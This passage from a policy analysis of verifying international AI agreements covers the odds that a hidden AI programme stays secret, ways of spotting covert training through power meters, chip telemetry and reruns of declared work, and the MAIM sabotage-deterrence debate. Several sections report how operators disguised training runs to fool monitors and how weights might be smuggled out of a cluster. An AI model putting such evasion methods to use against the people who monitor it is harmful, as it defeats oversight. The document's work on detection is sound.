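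| 150 | 0.3% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

The formula's range for 1,000 people is too wide to show whether a hidden AI programme of that size would probably stay secret. It does show that secrecy depends heavily on how many people know. An AI programme might need about a hundredth as many staff as Biopreparat, which would make it correspondingly harder to expose through its people.

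Biopreparat provides a rough check on these rates. It had 30,000 people and had existed for about 15 years when Pasechnik defected. For a programme that size, the lowest rate implies an even chance of exposure within six years and an 18 per cent chance of staying secret for 15. At the highest rate, the chance of staying secret for 15 years would be less than one in a million. One case can't establish the right rate, but the FBI rate is clearly no guide to a closed state that severely punishes talking.

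The three scandals are a poor basis for estimating *p*. All of them came to light, so the sample leaves out secrets that lasted. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing the secret, though he accepts that far fewer did. If only 3,000 knew, the estimate of *p* would be ten times higher. The Tuskegee doctors published their results in medical journals for decades, so their study hardly measures how well people keep secrets.

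The formula also assumes that people leak independently, but one arrest may frighten everyone else into silence, or one defection may encourage another. Whole programmes also differ in how loyal or frightened their staff are. Suppose that half of all programmes have the lowest *p* and half have the highest. Among programmes with 1,000 people, 34 per cent would leak within five years. Putting the average *p* into the formula gives 44 per cent, which overstates the risk of a leak because leaks are concentrated in the less disciplined half.

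The rate at which secrets leak isn't constant either. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, describes the process as memoryless, so a secret kept for ten years is as likely to come out tomorrow as a new one. But Pasechnik and Alibek left as the Soviet system was weakening and then collapsing, when leaving had become easier and there was less to stay loyal to. A hidden AI programme might likewise stay secret for years and then be exposed during a political crisis.

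Grimes's original paper had a separate mistake in cases where the number of conspirators changed over time. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that some of its curves showed the cumulative chance of exposure falling, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* by adding up the changing rate year by year. The table above uses a fixed number of people, so the error doesn't affect it. However, the formula still treats a yearly probability, which can never exceed one, as a rate. Even a million conspirators who were likely to talk would therefore have a 37 per cent chance of keeping the secret for the first year. For 1,000 people at the highest *p*, multiplying together everyone's chances of staying silent for five years gives a 71 per cent chance of exposure, instead of the formula's 66 per cent.

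### Whistleblowers and interviews

An agreement could try to make it more likely that someone reveals a programme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. Three depend on equipment. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These three need no new technology, so governments could use them soonest.

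A whistleblower programme gives staff a safe way to report violations to inspectors without publishing technical secrets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests anonymous reporting channels, legal protection and cash rewards, modelled on the programme run by the SEC, the US financial regulator. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case revealed by three whistleblowers, who together received $83 million.

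The comparison makes the prospects for AI verification look somewhat better than they are. The SEC operates in a country whose courts protect informants, and it pays them from money it has collected. Someone who reports a secret state programme may face a treason charge and have relatives still within the state's reach, so a reward is worth much less without a way to get the family out.

Wasil and colleagues recognise that a government may stop its staff from contacting inspectors, so they suggest regular in-person interviews, which give every employee a chance to speak without having to seek one. Inspectors can also question people separately about the same months of work and compare their answers with each other and with the records. Honest staff will disagree on small things, but large contradictions about who worked where, or what a cluster was doing, would justify an inspection.

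Interviews work best when inspectors already know whom to ask for. People working on a hidden programme won't appear on a declared staff list, but their former colleagues may know that they left and where they said they were going. Publications help because an inspector with DeepSeek's author lists could ask about each author by name.

Scher and Thiergart judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and could check a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Their caution fits the history better. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of potential whistleblowers, but about 15 years passed before one senior enough to settle the matter reached the West. He had to defect because there were no inspectors he could tell. Regular interviews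 might have exposed the programme sooner, but nobody has tested them on an AI programme. Better lie detectors could also help, although Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

### When silence is normal

Flyorov's method would work badly on AI companies today, because they withhold research for ordinary commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the hardware and the amount of training compute. A laboratory may stop publishing because it has joined a state programme or because it wants to sell what it has found.

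Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a laboratory is doing secret state work, and that such work would silence it 90 per cent of the time. If innocent laboratories fall silent only 5 per cent of the time, as was perhaps true of physicists in 1940, silence raises the analyst's belief to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82 per cent.

If 60 per cent of innocent laboratories stop publishing, the belief that a silent laboratory is hiding a programme rises only to 27 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate how commercial secrecy makes a state's secrecy harder to notice. A combination of signs would be more informative, though still only grounds for suspicion. For example, a group might stop publishing, cancel its conference talks and leave its employer without joining a competitor.

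AI systems may weaken the evidence further by doing work that now needs researchers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. If agents let a programme of 1,000 people shrink to 150, its chance of exposure over five years at Grimes's highest rate would fall from 66 to 17 per cent. It would also place fewer advertisements and take fewer people away from visible careers. This is still a forecast, since OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff in 2026. But much of the industry's hiring is for selling and supporting products, so this growth doesn't show that a secret programme would need more people.

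## Whether prohibited work can be hidden in a declared data centre

A state that can't hide its hardware or its staff could do forbidden work in a data centre that inspectors already know about. It could use the same chips to train a prohibited model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Inspectors could tell the difference by reading the code and the data, but these contain trade secrets and customers' private messages, and no government would give a rival's inspectors access to the weights of its best models. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to measure what kind of work the chips are doing, and how much of it, without revealing the code, data or weights.

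A typical proposal would forbid training above a compute threshold but allow *inference* (running a finished model). A milder US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

### Why training has a rhythm

Large training runs use thousands of chips that work in step. Groups of chips process separate batches of data and then exchange updates, and no group can start the next step until the slowest chip has finished.

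Power use is high while the chips calculate and drops by about 30 per cent while they exchange results, in a cycle that typically lasts about a second. Scher and Thiergart note that these swings reached tens of megawatts when Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model. The exchange is also visible in network traffic, because after each step the groups of chips send each other about as much data as the whole model contains.

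Inference has no shared rhythm like this. Requests arrive at random, and chips that serve different customers don't have to wait for each other.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model has to produce many attempts at a task before the developer adjusts its weights. Producing an attempt is physically the same work as answering a customer. If generating a token takes one unit of computation, training on it takes about three, because calculating the changes to the weights takes twice as much computation as running the model. A developer that trains on only one attempt in ten therefore uses ten units on generation for every three on training. In that case, 77 per cent of the compute that went into the new model would look like inference, and an inspector who counted only the recognisable training would miss it. Negotiators would have to decide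 whether generated attempts count towards the threshold, and inspectors would need a way to tell them from customers' answers.

### Measuring a site's power

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether a meter on the power supply could detect the rhythm of training. The study had no measurements from a real site with many chips, so it used a simulated one. One large job took 90 per cent of the AI load, and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The large job was training in some simulations and inference in others. The meter took 20 readings a second for five minutes.

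The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested. A search for one fixed frequency found 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 per cent of those with moderate drift. The team therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It cuts the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and finds the strongest sequence of frequencies that shifts only slowly from one piece to the next. This method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs and gave a false alarm in 1 per cent of the recordings where the large job was inference.

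The team also simulated eight ways to disguise a run. Only one kind of disguise worked well, and its strongest version hid the training in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. A day contains 288 such periods, so at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, and inspectors couldn't act on any one of them. Combining the evidence from the whole day exposed 87 per cent of the disguised runs and falsely accused about one innocent site in a thousand. Nearly all of the other 13 per cent would have escaped however long the test continued.

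The disguise also made learning less efficient. In a trial on a real chip, a small language model needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same performance, or 81 per cent more after careful tuning. If a frontier model also needed 93 per cent more, a 100-day training run would take 193 days. Nobody knows whether it would need that much, since the model in the trial had only 30 million parameters. The results also cover only the disguises that the team thought of.

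A regular cycle in power draw doesn't prove that training is taking place. Large batches of inference or a chip's own power controls can also produce one. The meter's position also matters, because a site's electrical equipment may smooth the load before it reaches the meter.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing a site has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy per operation on Nvidia A100 chips varied about 25-fold with the type of arithmetic and the numbers involved. The same amount of electricity can therefore be used for very different amounts of work. The paper also calculated how much hidden work a power total would fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared type of arithmetic. With few other checks, the worst case was between 41 and 116 per cent. The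 figure can exceed 100 because some types of arithmetic run faster than others. With the strictest additional checks, which included rerunning the declared work, the upper limit fell to 5.9 per cent.

Even 5.9 per cent of a large site is a lot of compute. If the figure held for a site with 100,000 H100e, the hidden share could be as much as 5.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That would be enough to repeat Kimi K2.5's training run in about 11 days, although repeating Grok 4's would take about 2.7 years.

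### Monitoring individual chips

Nvidia's chips already report their temperature, power draw, memory use and how busy they are. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types, built from nine such readings. The readings were taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, and the jobs included training, inference, scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. On runs that weren't used to build it, the classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the other work. At a site with 100,000 chips and no training, that would mean about 3,000 false flags at any moment, so inspectors would have to set a stricter standard or look for groups of flagged chips.

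Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier. In each round they invented new disguises, measured how well these worked, and added the results to the classifier's training data, ending up with 20 families of disguise. To estimate how the classifier would handle an unforeseen disguise, they left one family at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on the omitted family. On average, it recognised about 92 per cent of the disguises in the omitted family.

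Disguises were hardest to recognise in the last round, when the evader could study the inner workings of the previous classifier. The retrained classifier recognised 43 to 87 per cent of the disguises from that round that it had not been trained on. This suggests that inspectors should keep the details of their classifier secret and update it often. Jobs that ran on several chips at once were much easier to recognise (99.6 per cent or better), but the largest machines had only eight chips.

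Of the workloads tested, training mixed with a larger amount of inference was the closest to reinforcement learning. An earlier version of the classifier recognised only about half of these cases. After more training on other disguises, it recognised 87 to 100 per cent.

All this assumes that the readings are genuine. They come from chips whose software the operator controls, and nobody has yet built the tamper-resistant hardware that would guarantee them. An inspector could avoid the problem by clamping a sensor around the chip's power cable. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that Gargiulo and Kulp tried this in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. One disguise cut detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, but a second test raised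 it to at least 98 per cent.

Kimpson took a different approach that needs no examples of disguised training. Inspectors record the chip's current while it does its declared work, and a program later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from that recording. Kimpson hid short bursts of training in declared inference on a single chip. The monitor caught all 188 of the bursts he scored, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

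An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be an honest mistake. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation before anyone makes an accusation. A corrupted reference is a more serious weakness, because an operator who tampers with the original recordings can cause the monitor to miss training without any sign of trouble. Kimpson therefore advises inspectors to supervise the recording and to check the monitor regularly with training they run themselves. They would also need recordings from several days, because a monitor that used recordings from one short session flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. A commercial site that serves many models would need far more recordings than Kimpson's experiment, which used one small model.

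### Work split to stay under a limit

A developer could also break a large training run into pieces, each below the compute threshold, much as some bank customers divide a large payment into small ones to avoid a report. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could detect this mostly with records they already keep. Their paper includes no experiment.

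Their method has three steps:

1. Each cloud company records how much compute a job uses, how fast it runs and how much data its machines exchange, and flags any job that could be training.
2. The companies add up each customer's flagged jobs if these ran one after another or exchanged a lot of data.
3. If the total exceeds the limit, inspectors take a closer look.

The level for flagging a job has to be far below the limit. For a limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴. A customer who kept every job below that level would need more than 100 jobs to reach the limit, each lasting less than three days on 10,000 H100e running at 40 per cent of their top speed. The companies would also flag jobs for running unusually fast or for heavy traffic between machines. Seferis and Fist point out that a customer disguising a job can add activity to it but can't remove the computing that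 training needs.

They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier training run, that these companies know who their customers are, and that they share reports with each other or a regulator. These assumptions are reasonable when a company rents chips in a country that wants to enforce the rule. They are much weaker if the state itself is cheating, because it could order its cloud companies to falsify their records.

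Seferis and Fist identify one technical case in which the method fails, where developers learn to train parts of a frontier model almost independently. Even if the method works, it can only enforce the limit negotiators choose. A developer could train a model like Kimi K2.5 about 17 times before reaching 10²⁶ operations.

### Recording and rerunning declared work

Inspectors could also require the operator to keep complete records and then check some of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed for this. It sits on every cable between the cluster and the outside world and calculates a *hash*, or short digital fingerprint, of the data that passes through. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from the hash.

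The inspectors store only the hashes, and the operator stores the data. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes and the operator sends the corresponding data to a secure facility. Computers there check that the data matches the hashes, rerun the declared work and compare the results. The inspectors learn whether the results match but never see the data. The operator can't rewrite its records after learning which ones the inspectors chose, because altered records wouldn't match the original hashes. Optical splitters on the cables let each side check that the device sends the other side only what it should.

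A rerun is a useful test only if an honest operator passes it. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally the model's next word. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference already gives identical results if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same, and that DeepSeek has released software that makes its results repeatable with little loss of speed.

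If inspectors have to tolerate small differences, an operator could use them to smuggle information out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could, in the worst case, leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Their device also can't show what happens inside the cluster. A state could secretly train a model and use it on site, so inspectors would still need to account for the chips' time.

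### Why random checks deter

Rerunning everything would take as much hardware as the original work, but a small random sample can be enough. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100e in 100 groups of 1,000, and each group produces one record a day. Repeating Kimi K2.5's training run would take one group about 168 days, so the operator would have to falsify 168 records. If inspectors rerun 1 per cent of all records, chosen at random, the chance that they miss every false one is

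0.99¹⁶⁸ ≈ 0.18.

They would therefore catch the operator about 82 per cent of the time. Using more groups for fewer days wouldn't help the operator, because it would still have to falsify about 168 records.

| Share of records rerun | Hardware needed for reruns | Chance of catching the hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 H100e | 15% |
| 1% | 1,000 H100e | 82% |
| 2% | 2,000 H100e | 97% |
| 5% | 5,000 H100e | 99.98% |

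A state with a secret training run could lose the whole project, and perhaps the agreement, the first time a record fails inspection, whereas a tax evader may accept being caught occasionally if the savings from other years cover the fine. To keep the run hidden, the state would need all 168 false records to escape detection. Repeating Grok 4's run would mean falsifying about 14,500 records, and even if each had only a 1 per cent chance of being caught, the chance of all of them escaping would be effectively zero.

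Random checks are much weaker against short jobs. If the forbidden work needs only ten false records, a 1 per cent sample misses it about 90 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that every rerun of a false record exposes it. If only half of those reruns did, the chance of catching the 168-record run at 1 per cent would fall from 82 to 57 per cent.

Honest records can also fail a check. If one in 1,000 did, a site checked once a day would have a false alarm about every three years. Across 500 such sites, there would be about 180 false alarms a year, which would make a real violation easier to dismiss as another error.

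An operator might also leave the hidden work out of its records and claim that the chips were idle. Power readings would show that the chips were running, so reruns work better alongside a power meter.

### What researchers have tested

The methods differ greatly in how much testing they have had.

| Method | Evidence so far | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|
| Readings from the chips | Experiments on real hardware | 8 chips |
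| Sensor on a chip's power cable | Experiments on real hardware | 1 chip |
| Meter on a site's power supply | Simulation, with the costs of some disguises measured on a real chip | No real site |
| Limits on hidden work from total energy | Calculation from measurements | Single chips |
| Adding up split workloads | Argument | None |
| Recording a site's traffic | Design and software simulation | No device |
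| Rerunning declared inference | Repeatable software exists | A commercial model, without inspectors |

The largest machine in these experiments had eight chips, while a large data centre might have 100,000. Scale may help inspectors, since training on many chips has a stronger rhythm than training on one. But a large site also runs a much wider mix of jobs, and its operator can afford experts to design better disguises. The software simulation of the traffic recorder handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single data centre link can carry 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat their power study with real training on many chips, but they don't yet have the hardware.

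## What each route implies for deterrence by threatened sabotage

Inspectors can work inside a data centre only if its owner's government lets them in. A state that can't get access might instead threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if the project goes too far. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed this in 2025 and called it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without expecting to be destroyed in return.

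### The three premises

MAIM is partly a forecast that no great power would stand by while a rival gained sole control of superintelligence, because that rival could develop weapons nobody else could match and perhaps neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. It is also a proposal to make this reaction more predictable by having states tell each other what they would sabotage and how far they would go. The main aim is to deter an *intelligence recursion*, the proposal's term for fully autonomous AI research.

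Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to act first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It works only if three things are true:

1. States can see a rival's bid for dominance in time.
2. They can disable it.
3. The rival believes that they would, and holds back.

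The second premise has fairly good support. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They also say that most companies have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* notes that Iranian missiles have already hit Amazon data centres. But destroying a building may not stop the research for long, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* doubts that sabotage could deny a rival progress.

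Critics at RAND disputed the third premise. They argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well continue. This overlooks that a data centre also serves paying customers. A state that stopped voluntarily would keep that business, but an attack could destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply instead that threats can be useful even against a state determined to continue, because they make the riskiest methods less attractive and force it to spend money on protection.

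Under MAIM, responses would escalate from spying and covert interference that slows a training run, to more damaging cyberattacks, and finally to military strikes on data centres. The milder responses would serve partly as warnings. The proposal also recommends building data centres far from towns, so that a strike would kill fewer civilians.

### Arnold's objection

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't observe each other well enough for deterrence by threatened sabotage to work. He gives an example of a false alarm, in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when the chips are for a national cloud computing service. He also gives an example of a missed programme, in which the analysts overlook a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence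 first.

Analysts can see chips and data centres, but a better algorithm or a way to learn from less data may matter just as much and is harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Progress may also come too quickly for analysts to interpret, and American intelligence would have to follow many Chinese developers at once. More spying could make things worse, because an agent who measures a rival's progress can also steal its methods. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence.

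Arnold fears a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack and therefore wants to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is fair, but a government that has already prepared its attacks and announced their triggers can act on a mistaken report more quickly than one that hasn't. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. In 2026, the longest delay between Anthropic finishing a model and the public learning of it was about four months. A delay that long would leave rivals eight months to respond if the recursion took a year, but none if it took three months, so in that case they would need to learn of it much sooner than the public does.

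Proponents of deterrence by sabotage answer that red lines needn't be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would know if the grid failed, so rivals are uncertain only about how much damage would provoke a response. They may not know that a recursion has happened at all.

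Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a rival would reveal its intentions if it responded to early interference by hardening its sites and refusing to talk. Refusing to talk is some evidence that a rival plans to dominate others, but hardening is much weaker evidence, because a developer with no such plan also has to protect its models from thieves, and any state threatened with sabotage has reason to protect its sites.

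### Why a good warning is often wrong

Suppose an intelligence service assesses 1,000 foreign AI projects, 20 of which are real bids for dominance. It recognises 90 per cent of the real bids and correctly clears 90 per cent of the ordinary projects. These numbers are invented.

It raises 18 correct alarms. It also raises alarms about a tenth of the 980 ordinary projects, which makes 98 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

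18 ÷ (18 + 98) ≈ 16 per cent.

A method that judges nine projects in ten correctly is thus wrong in 84 per cent of its alarms, because real bids are rare. The service could demand more evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more real bids.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real bids caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning from the method above | 18 | 98 | 16% |
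| Two independent warnings of the same quality | About 16 | About 10 | 62% |
| A stricter method that catches 50% and wrongly flags 1% | 10 | About 10 | 51% |

Two warnings help a great deal if they are independent. Often they aren't, because two agencies may be relying on the same informant or misreading the same chip purchase in the same way.

A government might attack even when it knows the alarm is probably false. If it attacked after a single warning, it would make 98 mistaken attacks for every 18 that stopped a real bid, or about 5.4 to one. If it thinks missing a real bid is more than 5.4 times as bad as attacking an innocent project, attacking on every alarm looks like the better policy. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence could easily think so, although a mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed state might also be catastrophic.

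The calculation partly supports an escalation ladder. A private warning or a demand for an explanation does little harm if the alarm is false, so a government can reasonably use one at 16 per cent confidence, but it should be far surer before a missile strike. The ladder helps only if governments stay on the lower steps while they look for better evidence, and they would be under pressure to skip steps if a rival were moving fast.

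### What a rival would see on each route

| Route | What a rival would see | When | What it might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to scale | Construction, chip purchases and released models | Up to two years before a site opens | That commercial growth is a bid for dominance |
| Undisclosed capability | The buildings, but not the research inside | Months late, or sooner with good spies | That the released models are the best ones, or that the secret ones are much better than they are |
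| Hidden programme | Fragments, such as missing chips or researchers | Perhaps years late | That no evidence means no programme, or that a closely guarded military site is one |
| Catch-up | A published model, or nothing after a theft | On release, or never | That a country with few chips must be far behind |

MAIM best fits a race to scale, because a rival can see the data centres and reach them. But the same data centre can serve customers or support a bid for dominance. The electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025 while the company built a very large but ordinary business. Steady growth like this also gives a rival no obvious moment to act. MAIM further assumes that someone could stop even the United States or China, whereas the states Narang calls sprinters were too strong for others to stop.

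The recursion that MAIM is mainly meant to deter would probably start as an undisclosed capability at a site outsiders have watched for years. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and still found it hard to say whether the company had passed its own threshold for automated research. With much more at stake, a foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement about when research had become fully autonomous, using a few stolen documents. Lax security at the developer would help the service, but measures that protect models from theft would also give a nervous rival less information.

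With a hidden programme, the first two premises both fail, because rivals can't disable a site they haven't found. A state that is confident of staying hidden has little reason to fear the threat. An innocent state can't prove that it has no secret site, so it may face sabotage whatever it does. But if the AI Futures Project is right that a small hidden programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, a rival could keep looking for evidence instead of striking on its first suspicion.

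Catch-up mostly falls outside MAIM, because a follower usually isn't close to dominating anyone and a downloaded model survives the loss of any one data centre. But followers limit what sabotage of a leader can achieve. Two critics of MAIM, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, note that China and the United States are probably only months apart. If other developers in the leading country are also months behind, wrecking the most advanced project might gain the attacker only those months. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one, so a few months could be decisive. Sabotage would then have to come at almost exactly the right time.

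### Whether threats drive programmes out of sight

A state threatened with sabotage has reason to hide its AI development. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on that development. A state can make the attack look futile by hardening or concealing its facilities, threaten to punish the attacker, or offer rewards for restraint, such as transparency or shared technology. It may try concealment first, since that requires no one else's agreement. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress. This would be rational for each state, but it would make every other state's estimates less accurate.

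MAIM's authors recognise the problem and ask states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. They also think protection is too expensive for a state that wants to stay competitive. Rahman's threefold hardware cost for training spread across many small sites gives a rough idea of the price. At that cost, a fixed stock of chips would do a third as much useful work. Suppose a rival has a probability *q* of destroying the work at an open site, and suppose, generously, that a dispersed programme is completely safe. Dispersal then produces more work on average if

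1/3 > 1 − *q*,

or when *q* is more than two thirds.

On this crude measure, hiding a programme is worthwhile only if the threatened sabotage would probably succeed, and MAIM depends on threats of that kind. A real government might disperse earlier because it can't bear to lose everything at once, or later because training at a third of the speed would be too slow.

The comparison with Iran should worry MAIM's supporters. The bombing of June 2025 may have set back Iran's programme, but Iran still bars inspectors from the bombed sites, so outsiders are less sure where its nuclear material is. An attack on a data centre could similarly end any cooperation that had let the attacker see inside it.

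*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends almost the opposite of MAIM. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks, so that attacking it achieves little. During the Cold War, nuclear forces that could survive a first strike similarly gave both sides less reason to strike early. But if every country's AI industry could survive sabotage, nobody could use sabotage to stop a real bid for dominance.

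### Stokes's report

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. It considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. Stokes warns that these phases may blur together if the arrival of AGI is neither a distinct event nor observable, the same problem Arnold raises.

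Stokes also questions how much is at stake. A state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost, which he thinks may sometimes prove unworkable. If so, a rival's breakthrough is less frightening than MAIM assumes, and a mistaken attack is harder to justify. He also finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. An American analyst who assumes every large Chinese data centre is part of a race to AGI is therefore likely to raise false alarms.

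Press coverage concentrated on bombing. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage in which a state that has fallen behind could sabotage the leader through infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to TechRadar, he called missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. The report's summary is milder than the headlines. It recommends that the United States hold a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. At an event after publication, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department should start working out what intelligence would justify such an attack. It is sensible to settle this before a crisis, though the base-rate example suggests how hard it will be.

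CNAS also recommends better tracking of the inputs to AGI and the capabilities of leading systems, diplomatic channels with China, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Copying or stealing the technology would make the United States a catch-up developer. Preparing to do so also gives China a reason to hide its best work, even if it doesn't expect a missile strike.

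The editorial "Military strikes on China's data centers?" in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* called talk of such strikes indistinguishable from terrorism and part of a wider American effort to contain China's technology. An editorial isn't good evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think, and they would have reason to sound outraged whether or not the threat deterred them. Still, it suggests that Beijing may interpret a narrow warning about AGI as a general threat to Chinese computing.

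### Whether visibility calms a rivalry

All of this assumes that states are safer when they can see each other's progress. Sarah Kreps makes the best case for that in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when each was deeply uncertain about the other. She would prefer fast AI development that rivals can observe to slow development that they can't. Rivals wouldn't need to disclose their code, because published test results, the scale of training and signs such as energy use could show enough for governments to adjust their expectations gradually.

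These signs are mostly available in a race to scale, and they reveal much less about an undisclosed capability. Kreps admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage.

In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that fast competition is itself dangerous because developers cut corners. He writes that companies once held models back for months, but outside testers now typically get days or weeks. He also warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Clear evidence that the rival was close would make that fear worse. Seeing a rival's progress therefore calms a state mainly when it shows that the gap is small or that there is still time to respond.

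James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AGI could neutralise a well-protected nuclear force. An attacker couldn't rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep vital systems off networks. A government that agreed would have much less reason to attack in response to a doubtful warning, since its survival wouldn't depend on stopping every rival project. Mueller cautions that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a government could start a war over a capability its rival was never going to have.

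## What each route implies for arms control agreements

A government that acts on a doubtful warning may sabotage an innocent project. An arms control agreement could give it better evidence by requiring the parties to admit each other's inspectors or monitoring equipment. States have accepted such monitoring for some weapons and refused it for others.

### Why some weapons are easier to limit

Almost every military technology also has peaceful uses, so in 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared technologies on two scales. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. When it is low, inspectors have to look closely to detect cheating. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, a close look also reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

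| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreements with little or no inspection, as with warships and aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspection, as with nuclear technology | Almost no agreements, as with drones and cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies. Long-range rockets are their most useful case, because the prospects for an agreement changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans asked for extensive inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while larger, liquid-fuelled space rockets took off from well-known sites.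 American analysts could now tell them apart without inspections, so the United States dropped its demand for them and the two sides agreed to limits.

The theory is only a rough guide to AI. Just five of the 24 technologies fall in the worst group. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, so they did not test the theory on chips. They also set aside other influences, such as intense fear, which might lead two governments to accept inspections they would normally refuse.

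### Chips, models and research

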